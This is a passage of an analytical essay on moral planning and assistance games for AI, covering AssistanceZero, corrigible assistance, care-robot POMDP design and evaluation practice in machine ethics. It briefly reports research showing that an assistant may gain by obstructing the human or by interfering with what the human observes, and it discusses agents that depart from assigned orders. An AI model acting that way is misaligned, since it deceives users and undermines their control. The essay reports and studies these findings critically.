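
The reward was too noisy to learn from. Both players receive the same reward, so much of it depends on what the human does. Even a sensible guess about an unseen house is often wrong, and the effects of one action are hard to isolate in a game of up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

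Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra signal for choosing the right type, raised its share of the house to about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. When they also trained PPO to predict the house, with everything else unchanged, the assistant's share fell to about 3%. Learning to predict the goal evidently didn't help PPO, which had no direct way to use the prediction to choose its actions.

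### Predicting the house, then searching

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AssistanceZero's network takes the history of the game as input and produces a list of promising actions, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action.

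The search uses these outputs to simulate possible futures. It picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's prediction and computes the new state of the grid. It then averages the reward over the possible houses. When the search reaches a situation it has not simulated, the network estimates the value of everything that follows.

In training, the program simulates 100 futures before each action. The network then learns to suggest the actions the search ranked highest, and to predict the houses and human actions that occurred in the practice games. Under the published settings, training runs for about 8.2 million steps, or roughly 5,500 full-length games. The PPO settings give about 4.9 million, so the comparison is not quite even.

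Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games, on houses that it had not seen in training. The human was a program that imitated real players. "Human actions" here are only the placing and breaking of blocks:

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human actions | Share built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
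| PPO, best version | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did 21% less work and the pair finished more of the house. The differences are far larger than the error margins. In a smaller test, a version of the network with no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing, as expected if the assistant has to infer the goal from past actions.

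### Where the planning does its work

Removing the search during the test made no measurable difference. The network had already learned to choose well without it, so the benefit of planning came from its use in training.

Despite this result, search might still help after training if it ran for longer. In the tests, the assistant simulated only 20 futures before each action, which is very few for a game with thousands of actions. This was roughly the number that the graphics card could run in real time.

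It is also unclear how much of the 27% comes from looking ahead. The paper reports no test of a program that predicts the house and places any block more than 50% likely to be right, without simulating anything. The theorem about assistants that never look ahead suggests that such a program might do well here, where unhelpful actions do little harm.

A trained network is fast enough for a robot that must act immediately, but it lacks the error bounds that some solvers provide. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) accept that AssistanceZero performs well in practice, but say that provably optimal learning had remained an open problem. They study a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, then the assistant responds once. Even with ten goals and five actions for each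 player, this game has about 30 billion pairs of policies.

Over many rounds, their polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a reward close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, or higher. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general. The guarantee holds only if the human follows one of the algorithms too, which a man in a care home is unlikely to do.

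### Choosing a model of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the human player. Two simply maximised reward. Three imitated recordings of 18 games by five people, and three more combined imitation with search. The table shows some of them playing alone. A lower prediction error means that the model was better at predicting what real people did next:

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
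|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96 | 100 |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17 | 71 |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44 | 91 |
| Real players | – | 42 | 95 |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Imitation predicted people well, but its small mistakes accumulated and its houses fell behind theirs. Adding search to imitation corrected most of this. The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Treating people as rational reward-maximisers is the simplest way to model them, but the assistants trained with those models did worst. The assistants trained with imitation and search did best overall.

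A human model can also determine whether people are able to correct a machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If the person wants an L, they can place the next block on top or at the side equally well, but if they want the other shape, they must place it at the side.

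Suppose the robot starts out 75% confident that the person wants an L, and assumes that people who want an L choose between the two positions at random. A block at the side then raises the robot's belief that the person wants the other shape from 25% to only 40%, so it completes the L. A block on top also leads to an L, so the person has no way to get the other shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. It infers that someone who wanted an L would have placed the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. A person who understands the robot can now get either shape. But if people who want an L really do choose at random, half of them will get the wrong shape, and the robot will be wrong 37.5% of the time instead of 25%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that people still have more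 control over the outcome, whether or not the robot's assumption about them is accurate.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives to deceive, because the reward depends on what people want and not on whether they approve. That may not hold when the players see only part of the world. *Observation Interference* (2024) shows that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes if the human follows the Boltzmann model. In this common model of imperfect rationality, people usually, but not always, choose the better action.

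Simulated people remain common in this research. In one test in *MindZero* (2026), for instance, the simulated human takes the shortest path to an object but acts at random 15% of the time. The assistant also follows separate rules that require it to yield to the human and keep out of the way.

### Sixteen players

In a harder test with real players, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each a different house to build five times. After a practice build, participants built the house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with a program trained to imitate a human assistant, in varying order. They could see a transparent blueprint of their house, but the assistants could not. Nobody told them which assistant they were playing with.

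Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero received 3.1 ± 0.4, the human assistant 4.0 ± 0.5 and the imitating program 1.7 ± 0.3 (90% confidence intervals). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone, although the test was one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game it had built the walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that the assistant then helped break the rest. The network had learned to infer, without a programmed rule, that a player who breaks a block at the top of a wall probably wants a lower wall.

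The study had only 16 participants and one kind of task, so it shows that the assistant can help real players, but not how well it would do elsewhere. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to the usual method of training chatbots, which uses people's ratings of their answers. The authors didn't test the ratings method, which they say is hard to apply to Minecraft. The imitating program stands in for an earlier stage of chatbot training.

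### From houses to moral problems

Some situations in a care home are much like the building game. When the robot lays the table, the man knows where he wants his cup, he can move it if the robot gets it wrong, and nobody else is affected. Hardly any of these conditions hold on the night of the alarm.

A wrong block loses one point, and breaking it wins the point back, so the assistant should place a block as soon as it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a correct action gained 1 and a mistake lost 1,000, the assistant would need to be more than 99.9% sure. Giving a man the wrong tablets is a mistake of this kind, and a robot that waited for such certainty might never help him with his tablets. The robot also couldn't learn from his corrections if its first mistake did lasting harm.

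People can reverse a mistake only if they notice it. *Position* (2026), a paper about assistants for blind and visually impaired people, criticises designers for assuming that users can see an error and correct it. A player can see that a wall is too high, but the man can't tell by looking at a tablet that it is the wrong dose.

The Minecraft assistant has no action for asking a question, so it can't resolve its doubts before acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversation, where an assistant can ask what the user means. A language model plays the user, and the assistant plans with a different model of the user to make the test more realistic. Asking was also the option that mattered most in Cake or Death, though the hidden fact there was what is right rather than what a user intends.

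It is also much harder to define the reward for a moral problem. Correct blocks are easy to count, and each counts the same regardless of the others. But the value of calling the man's daughter may depend on whether the robot has already called an ambulance, so adding up the values of separate actions could give the wrong total. The simulator also supplied the correct house for every practice game during training. Training a moral assistant the same way would require a large collection of situations labeled with the right answers, and people disagree about those answers.

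The participants had a blueprint, but people facing a moral decision often don't know what they want. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* criticises the standard assistance game for assuming that people know their own reward function. The 2019 paper it looks back on studied people who are still finding out what they like, as one does with an unfamiliar food. An assistant helping such a person has to estimate both her goal and what she believes about it. With ten possible goals, an ordinary assistant keeps ten probabilities. If the human is also unsure, and divides her confidence among the goals in steps of 10%, she could hold any of 92,378 different beliefs. The assistant has to consider every combination of belief and goal, 923,780 in all.

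The same writer thinks assistance games have proved too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. AssistanceZero weakens this criticism on size, but not on people's uncertainty about their own goals. In a follow-up post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the writer says it is not at all obvious how to account for that uncertainty.

The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. A participant who wanted to build a ship might have received much less help. An open-source demonstration described in Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* uses the same setup, also in Minecraft, although the company promises wider uses. Moral rules and habits are most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, but the experiments don't test an unfamiliar kind of goal.

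An assistance game with one human also leaves out everybody else. If Hal were the user, the assistant would infer from his behaviour that he wanted Carla's insulin and help him get into her house. Carla's welfare would count only as far as Hal cared about it. Adding her as a second user would raise the question of how to combine two people's goals, which the assistant could not settle by watching them. Abel and colleagues made the right moral values the hidden fact, whereas in an assistance game the hidden fact is what one person wants, so an assistant could infer it perfectly and still help that person do wrong.

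## What a real situation adds to a written dilemma

In a trolley problem, the author tells the reader how many people are on each track and what the lever does, but in a real home nobody has picked out the relevant facts beforehand. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that researchers misapply such thought experiments when they use them to validate the decisions of self-driving cars, though it accepts that dilemmas have other uses in machine ethics.

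Suppose the care robot brings the man his evening blood pressure tablets. He pushes them away, says he isn't taking them, and asks the robot not to tell his daughter, who has asked it to let her know if anything is wrong. Before a solver can be used, somebody has to describe this situation as states, actions, observations and rewards.

### Writing the case down

The designer might begin with the facts that could matter, such as whether the patient missed a dose yesterday, whether the tablets make him dizzy, whether he is in low spirits, and whether he understands what the tablets are for. Understanding is hard to record as a yes or no, because someone with early dementia may understand on some evenings and not on others, or grasp one risk and not another. To record it that way, the designer has to decide how much understanding a person needs before others must respect his refusal. If the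 designer leaves out the patient's reasons for refusing, the model treats the refusal as an obstacle to get round.

The robot could ask him why, try again in an hour, drop the matter, call a nurse or tell his daughter. It could also crush the tablets into his soup. If the designer lists this action, the solver will choose it whenever it has the highest expected value. If she leaves it out, she has imposed a moral constraint without stating it. The designer also has to decide whether telling the daughter unprompted and answering her honestly when she asks are different actions. If the model treats them as one action, the robot can't follow a policy of keeping quiet unless asked.

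The choice of observations affects privacy. The dispenser records whether a tablet has come out, but not whether he swallowed it. A camera in the bathroom would show whether he flushes his tablets away. The planner can weigh the intrusion of walking into his bedroom against the information gained, because walking in is one of its actions, but it would not weigh the intrusion of the camera, because the designer would have installed it before planning began.

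Finally, each outcome must be given a number for how good or bad it is. If the numbers don't account for breaking a confidence, the robot will tell his daughter whenever doing so improves his health even slightly.

### Thirty facts

If the designer describes the situation with thirty yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible states. For each action, the transition function needs a probability for every pair of present and next states, which makes 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, probabilities. At four bytes per number, the table for one action would fill about 230,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

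Most facts don't directly affect most others. Whether his blood pressure is high tomorrow may depend mainly on whether it is high tonight, whether he takes the tablet and whether he is anxious. If each of the thirty facts depends on three facts like this, the designer needs one probability for each of the eight combinations of those three, or 240 in total. Six actions need at most 1,440 probabilities, which fit in a spreadsheet. This assumes that the facts change independently of one another, given the present state.

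The model is now short enough to write, but it still has more than a billion states, and effects spread from one fact to another. A fact that depends on three others after one step may depend on nine after two steps, 27 after three and all 30 after four. The robot therefore can't generally plan for his blood pressure, his mood and his trust separately and then combine the answers. Its belief may need a separate probability for every state, which would take about 4.3 gigabytes, and an exact policy has to cover every belief the robot might reach. A solver that samples possible futures avoids listing the states, but it may miss rare harms.

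MineSweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, shows the difference between writing a model and solving it. The rules are short, but in one experiment in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, a planner given correct models of the game still failed at the two harder levels, where winning takes 30 or 54 safe moves in a row.

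### Facts that are missing from the list

Computing time is only one difficulty. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Stenseke calls this treatment of computational limits informal. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, counts Brundage among the less optimistic writers on machine ethics. He adds that it isn't always clear whether these writers reject only machines that are full moral agents or more limited systems too. The care robot only needs to be a limited system, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't settle whether it would be good enough.

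Suppose the robot's model allows only two explanations for the man's refusal to take his tablets. Either he is confused (probability 0.3) or he has made up his mind (0.7). He is refusing because the tablets make him dizzy, which the model leaves out. When he stands up, he grips the table. The model gives this a probability of 0.02 if he is confused and 0.01 if he has made up his mind, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that he is confused to 0.46. The robot is now close to treating him as unable to decide for himself, even though he has a good reason to refuse.

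The best reply is that the robot can detect that something is wrong. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the observation under the model as a whole, here 0.013. Several observations this unlikely suggest that the true explanation isn't on the list, so the robot can ask him or call a nurse. This safeguard is useful and takes almost no extra computation, but unlikely things also happen by chance. If 1.3% of observations look this surprising even when the model is right, a robot that makes 100 independent observations a day will have at least one false alarm on 73% of days. The safeguard also fails when a wrong explanation fits the observations well. A man skipping doses because he can't afford the next prescription may look just like one who has made up his mind.

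### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Although doctors have measured how much blood pressure tablets reduce the risk of a stroke, nobody has measured how likely this man is to stop confiding in a robot that has told his daughter something.

A rough estimate of the risk may be enough. Suppose serious illness has a value of −1,000 and a broken confidence −20, and telling his daughter would halve his risk of serious illness. If the risk is p, telling her gains 500p in expected value and loses 20, so the robot should tell her only if p is above 4%. If the nurse thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 1%, the robot should keep quiet, and a more precise figure wouldn't change that. If she thinks it is between 1% and 10%, the decision requires a more precise estimate, because that range includes 4%.

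Uncertain probabilities are harder to check together than one at a time. If each of the 240 probabilities for one action could be either a low or a high estimate, there are about 1.8 × 10⁷² combinations. A designer who varies them separately can miss errors that matter only in combination.

Language models may help to estimate the probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested their estimates on real-world Bayesian networks whose structure the researchers supplied. Combining these estimates with data gave better results than using the data alone or starting from the assumption that every outcome was equally likely.

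One simple way to combine a language model's estimate with real records is to count the estimate as a number of imaginary cases. If the model puts the chance of a side effect at 20%, and the designer counts this as ten cases, two of them have the side effect and eight don't. After five real patients without the side effect, the estimate falls to 2/15, or about 13%. As records accumulate, the model's guess matters less. There may be no records of the man's trust in the robot, so the planner would use that guess unchanged.

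### Health, privacy and trust on one scale

The values −1,000 and −20 aren't based on measurements either. Vishwanath and colleagues found that changing the reward function was the most common way to make reinforcement learners behave ethically, but that most of the papers they reviewed didn't explicitly state their ethical theory.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a programmer should penalise a one-minute delay in delivering medicine by 10 rather than 50. They note that published reward functions for self-driving cars penalise a collision by anywhere from 10 to 1,000. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use. When a drone carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, for instance, the reward depends on the expected survival rate, 0.549 × t^(−0.584), where t is the time in minutes. A delay from one minute to two lowers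 survival from 55% to 37%, while a delay from ten to eleven lowers it by less than one percentage point. A fixed penalty per minute would treat the two delays as equally bad.

They compared this method with hand-set rewards in three simulated tasks: delivering the defibrillator, bringing aid to a disaster area and flying over a game reserve without scaring the animals. Each task had five maps, and a programmer tried five sets of rewards on each map. Over the game reserve, the agent with the specialist model never disturbed the animals, while the agents with hand-set rewards often did. In the disaster task, it usually did better than the average hand-set agent, but some hand-set agents beat it. In the defibrillator task, it only matched the best of them. The hand-set agents' results varied widely with the numbers chosen, which is good evidence of the problem with setting rewards by hand.

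The evidence for the solution is weaker. Rigley and colleagues largely measured success with the same formulas they had used as rewards, which favours agents trained on those formulas. The formulas can also contain moral judgements. The one for disasters multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and the cost of damage, so doubling the cost counts as much as doubling the deaths. There is also no established formula for the man's wish to keep something from his daughter.

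The designer could ask the man instead. Suppose he would accept up to a 2% chance of serious illness to keep the matter private. A broken confidence is then 2% as bad as serious illness, which gives the penalty of 20. If his daughter would accept only a 0.1% chance on his behalf, the penalty falls to 1, and the robot should tell her once the risk is above 0.2% instead of 4%. The designer has to choose between the two answers. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that talking about values rather than ethics forces researchers to consider whose values they mean. Here there is a strong case for using the man's, provided that he understands the risk, which the designer had trouble reducing to yes or no.

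The robot could infer his values from his behaviour instead of asking him questions, but this is still difficult. His refusal may mean that he cares little about his health, that he hates feeling dizzy or that he thinks the tablets don't work. The first two explanations are about his values and the third is about his beliefs. To tell them apart, the robot needs assumptions about how he reasons, as the Minecraft assistant did.

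Another method avoids weighing moral value against the robot's ordinary task. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes agents with a separate reward for each. The designer combines the two rewards using the smallest moral weight that guarantees the best policy also has the highest moral value. This works well if the robot must choose between finishing the washing-up and helping the man off the floor. But his health, his privacy and his daughter's worry are all moral considerations, so the designer still has to weigh them against each other within the moral reward.

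### Applying moral words to sensor readings

A designer who wants to avoid numbers might instead write rules that the robot must keep promises and must not give medicine without consent. The man asks the robot not to tell his daughter, and it answers "All right". The microphone records the exact words, but not whether they amount to a promise. Later, he swallows the tablet after the robot has asked him five times. The dispenser and camera data show that he took it, but he may have consented or just given in because the robot kept asking.

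People apply words like "consent" and "coercion" every day, so a program could learn to apply them from examples. The planner could then treat "he consented" as a hidden fact and the program's output as an observation with a known error rate, like an alarm. This is a good approach for clear cases. If a person says yes, reaches for the glass and thanks the robot, very few people would call it coercion.

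Suppose, though, that three nurses label 100 recordings and agree on 80. The designer can measure the program's accuracy on those 80, but she has no agreed answer for the other 20. She could use the majority's label or let the nurse in charge decide, but either choice sets a policy for hard cases rather than discovering a hidden fact. Graff's article connects the limits of moral machines with moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice what matters in a situation, and with "uncodifiability", the idea that no set of rules fully captures what morality requires. A planner can act on a label once it has one, but much of the moral skill lies in choosing the right label.

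### When a language model writes the planning problem

Much recent work uses language models to turn ordinary descriptions into planning problems, mostly in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file gives the general rules, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Basic PDDL has no probabilities or hidden facts, so it is easier to translate a description into PDDL than into a POMDP.

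Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on 90 goals written by employees of their company, most of whom had no experience with PDDL. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain supplied, and the correct response was to report this. Each model instead wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of these 45. In a home, the man might ask the robot not to make him feel like a patient. If the domain cannot express this, a translator that produces "no reminders before noon" has changed his request without his knowledge.

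Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had language models write whole problem files. Their system accepted a file if it followed the rules of the language and the domain, a planner could solve it, a separate program confirmed the plan, and a language model acting as critic judged it faithful to the description. If a file failed, the language model could try twice more. The researchers then compared the files with reference versions. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

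| Language model | Basic problems: accepted | Basic problems: equivalent to the reference | Problems with time or quantities: accepted | Problems with time or quantities: matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

The stronger models handled basic problems almost perfectly. On problems involving time or quantities, GPT-5.5 produced 59 acceptable files out of 60, but only four matched the reference. The comparison was strict, so a file could differ from the reference and still describe the task reasonably. But some errors were serious, including missing starting quantities and a missing or wrong statement of what the planner should minimise or maximise. That statement is where a moral planner's values would go.

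Rosa and colleagues checked 24 files by hand, and the critic's verdicts matched theirs on 13. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. They conclude that the critic's verdicts are useful as feedback but can't establish on their own that a file is faithful.

All these tests supplied the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents a benchmark in which the language model must write both files, and tests whether the resulting plans run. It does not claim that the files mean the same as the originals, since a loose description can have several valid versions. A plan that hides the man's tablets in his soup would pass this test as long as it ran.

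Two projects have language models write POMDPs as computer programs. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) reports that the programs for how the world changes accounted for all the test data on seven problems. But during learning, the method could see the states that would be hidden from the agent. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* does without this access. The language model gets ten recorded runs and a list of the kinds of facts that make up a state. It writes a model, and a program tests how well the model predicts the recorded observations and sends the errors back for correction. In a maze with lava, a single attempt by the language model led to success in 8% of runs, while the full process, with these corrections, led to success in 83%.

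The remaining errors occurred where the recordings lacked the necessary information. In a task about stacking blocks, the agent won 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the method that could see hidden states. The researchers traced part of the difference to what the gripper does at the end of the row, which the recordings didn't make clear. When they sent the language model the same request for this task 50 times, it wrote an exactly correct model 36% of the time. Recordings from the man's home would have similar gaps. If the robot has never told his daughter a secret, the recordings can't show how he would react.

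Language models narrow the gap for facts that the robot can later observe, because the program can detect a wrong prediction and correct it. But no later observation can show that a broken confidence should have counted 50 instead of 20. A language model will supply a number if asked, and its numbers may be consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models 20 small Markov processes in which, for example, one starting state led to the good outcome 70% of the time and another 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, these starting states should be worth 7 and 2. The preferences of more capable models fitted this pattern better. Consistent values are easier to plan with, but they may not be the man's values or his daughter's. Using a language model to set them replaces the designer's unverified judgement with the language model's, which is also unverified.

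### Reconsidering an order halfway through

Since no model will be complete, a robot may have to reconsider its instructions when something unexpected happens. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that may depart from an assigned task for moral reasons. The paper calls it an open challenge to integrate moral considerations into agents that act in real time, follow human instructions and have incomplete knowledge of their domain.

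In one simulation, a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid has orders to save a particular one of five victims. It must reach any victim within 45 time units and can carry two at once. A rule forbids entering hazardous areas. The agents start with the same plan but differ in when they may change it. An "amoral" agent follows the order and ignores the rule, while a "deontic" agent follows both. A "utilitarian" agent also picks up another victim within five cells if this raises its utility score, and a "utilitarian-deontic" agent does the same while obeying the rule. A "dutiful" agent adds the condition that any detour must leave enough time to save the assigned victim.

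Over 1,000 random maps on which hazards didn't slow the vehicle, the agents saved the assigned victim this often:

| Agent | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% |

The dutiful agent also rescued an average of 1.54 people, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When hazards slowed the vehicle, the dutiful agent rescued the most people of the five agents. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral behaviour, and that purely utilitarian reasoning has limits.

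A simpler explanation for the utilitarian agent's poor results is that, when it considers a detour, it calculates its score only up to the moment of the pickup. The score gives 50 points for carrying a victim and subtracts 100 for each death and 1 for each unit of time. A victim five steps away therefore adds 50 and subtracts 5, and the later death of the assigned victim isn't counted. A utilitarian agent with a longer horizon would count that death and would often make the same choice as the dutiful agent. The experiment shows the value of checking a deadline before making a detour, which doesn't count against utilitarianism.

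The rule against entering hazardous areas also looks odd in these runs, because entering one neither slows the vehicle nor injures anyone. In a real fire, the rule would protect the rescuer. The deontic and dutiful agents, which obey the rule, each fail to save about 19% of the assigned victims. Hazardous areas cover up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the victims they missed were probably inside one.

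The agents also know their domain far more completely than a care robot would. The designers supplied the actions, the deadlines, the hazards and the weights in the utility score. The rules for changing a plan contain no probabilities, and they refer directly to victims and hazardous areas, so each new setting needs its own rules.

A dutiful rule would let the care robot depart from an order only if it could still keep its commitment. The rescue vehicle has one assigned victim, but the care robot has three instructions from two people: to make sure the man takes his tablets, to tell his daughter if anything is wrong, and to say nothing to her. It can't follow them all, so somebody still has to decide which one is the commitment.

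## What the studies share, where they differ, and how to read a feasibility claim

The care robot's problem combines many possible states, facts it cannot observe and people who disagree about what matters. None of the main moral planners handles more than two of these difficulties at once:

| | Cake or Death and the Burning Room (2016) | City driving (2021) | Lane merging (2021) | Lost insulin (2025) | Building in Minecraft (2025) |
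|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 3 and 32 | Not reported | About 100; over 1,700 per car in the largest timing tests | 286 combinations of state and time | Over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals |
| Hidden from the agent | Which act is right; what the person values | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Which house the player wants |
| Horizon | Not stated; plans of one or two actions | No fixed end, later steps discounted | No fixed end, later steps discounted | 20 steps | Games of up to 1,500 steps |
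| Solver | Hand calculation | Linear program | Linear program | Heuristic search, then comparison of outcomes | Neural network trained with tree search |
| Computing time | Not reported | Not reported | Under a second for 100 states | 52 to 77 milliseconds | Real time in play, after about 8.2 million training steps |
| Source of the values | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | No moral values; the researchers assigned the houses |
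| People who took part | None | Seven developers | None reported | None | Five recorded players, 16 testers |
| Main claim | The framework is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent | The method is accurate and usable | A planner can follow rules about others' welfare | The method suits small problems that need close ethical scrutiny | Assistance games can work in a large, complex setting |

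The planner that is uncertain about right and wrong has at most 32 states. The planner that handles an enormous number of possibilities is only trying to infer what a player wants to build. In the insulin problem, the moral theories disagree, but the agent observes the full state.

Surveys of the field don't report a study that combines all three difficulties either. The review by Vishwanath and colleagues lists two papers under POMDPs. One, by Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), is about social norms in interactive stories, which could have both hidden facts and many states. But the review classes it as deontological and describes its method as changing which actions the agent may take, so it seems to enforce norms rather than weigh rival moral views. The review covers papers published before 4 January 2024, and a newer study may exist.

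One reason for the gap is that each method relies on a shortcut that the other difficulties would rule out. The Minecraft assistant averages its reward over the possible houses, which works only because everyone agrees on how to score a house. The insulin planner traces every possible course of events, but a 1,500-step game would have about 10⁴⁵¹ of these if each step could turn out in two ways. The driving planners need a list of all the states. Combining these programs would therefore not produce a planner that handles all three difficulties.

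People took part in only two of the studies, and neither group judged whether a decision was morally right. In one, developers tested how easily they could enter moral rules, and in the other, Minecraft players rated how helpful the assistant was.

### Four claims that need different evidence

A researcher who builds and solves an example might be claiming that a planner can represent a moral situation, that it can solve this one, that the method will scale to larger ones, or that the planner's decisions are ethically good. These claims are easy to confuse because the same example appears to support them all.

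To show that a planner can express a situation, a researcher has to write the model and check that it keeps the distinctions that matter. Abel and colleagues mainly make this kind of claim, arguing that their framework is general enough "to theorize about an idealized ethical artificial agent". Two small dilemmas are reasonable evidence for it. *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (2017) adds to this evidence by writing both dilemmas in DTProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities and values, so their structure doesn't depend on one way of writing them. It also suggests extending Cake or Death with the probability that particular people like cake, so that the reward depends on who does.

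Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a single reward can express moral reasons properly. Smoking a cigarette is good in one respect, because it gives pleasure, and bad in another, because it damages health. Similarly, telling the man's daughter about his tablets might protect his health and break his confidence, and a single number doesn't show either effect. They think a separate reward for each value works better, as in a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, but they object that this method ranks the values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but in other situations the promise might matter more. The objection also applies to the insulin planner, which uses a fixed ranking. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* mentions that a moral theory could keep much more information about possible outcomes, but the computation required would grow exponentially.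 The planner may therefore be unable to solve a problem that is described more faithfully.

To show that a planner can solve a particular problem, a paper needs to report the policy, some evidence of how close it is to the best one, the running time and the computer used. The insulin study reports nearly all of this and has public code. The 2016 paper gives no running time, and its recommended policy for the Burning Room doesn't follow from its printed values.

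Showing that a method scales requires results for the same kind of problem at several sizes. Suppose a planner takes 0.1 seconds on a problem with ten yes-or-no facts. If each additional fact doubles the time, a problem with thirty facts will take about 29 hours, but if each adds only 10%, it will take less than a second. A single timing can't show which case applies. Among the moral planners, the lane-merging study comes closest to reporting results across a range of sizes, although its agent can see the whole state. The Minecraft study solves one very large problem, which doesn't show how performance changes with size.

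Larger examples alone do not establish feasibility. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) sets aside Cake or Death and the Burning Room because they have so few states, and proposes three larger tasks: Grab a Milk, Driving and Avoiding, and Driving and Rescuing. These are closer to everyday life, but they are three different tasks rather than one task at three sizes, so they don't show how computation grows with task size. The "human" behaviour in them comes from a program that moves at random while obeying ethical rules, so it can't show whether people would accept those rules.

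The last claim, that the decisions are ethically good, needs a standard from outside the model, and no study in the table supplies one. Svegliato and colleagues claim accuracy, but they mean that the policy obeys the rule it was given, and that rule may be a bad one. The insulin study defends Hal's theft as "matching intuition" because his life is at greater risk than Carla's. The solution to the small version of the same problem fails that test, because Hal waits at home and will probably die. Intuitions can be evidence, but the researchers would need to say whose they are and collect them before anyone sees the planner's answer.

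The moral standard also has to be separate from the task. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, partly by learning rewards from demonstrations. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mix success in the game with the intended moral penalties, leaving no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

### How researchers evaluate moral machines

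Weak evaluation is common in machine ethics generally. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers and recorded how each team had evaluated its system. Their classification has 50 entries, because one paper describes two systems:

| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Informal, such as a few example scenarios | 14 |
| Comparison with the judgement of experts or other people, or with laws | 15 |
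| Formal proof | 9 |
| Both comparison and proof | 1 |

According to the survey's text, over half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, but its table puts the share at exactly half. Researchers compared 16 systems with an outside standard: six with experts, six with non-experts only and four with laws. The survey lists the 2016 dilemmas as an informal evaluation by example. It lists no evaluation for the Utilibot Project, Christopher Cloos's 2005 design for a home robot that would use an MDP and maximise expected utility, much like the care robot.

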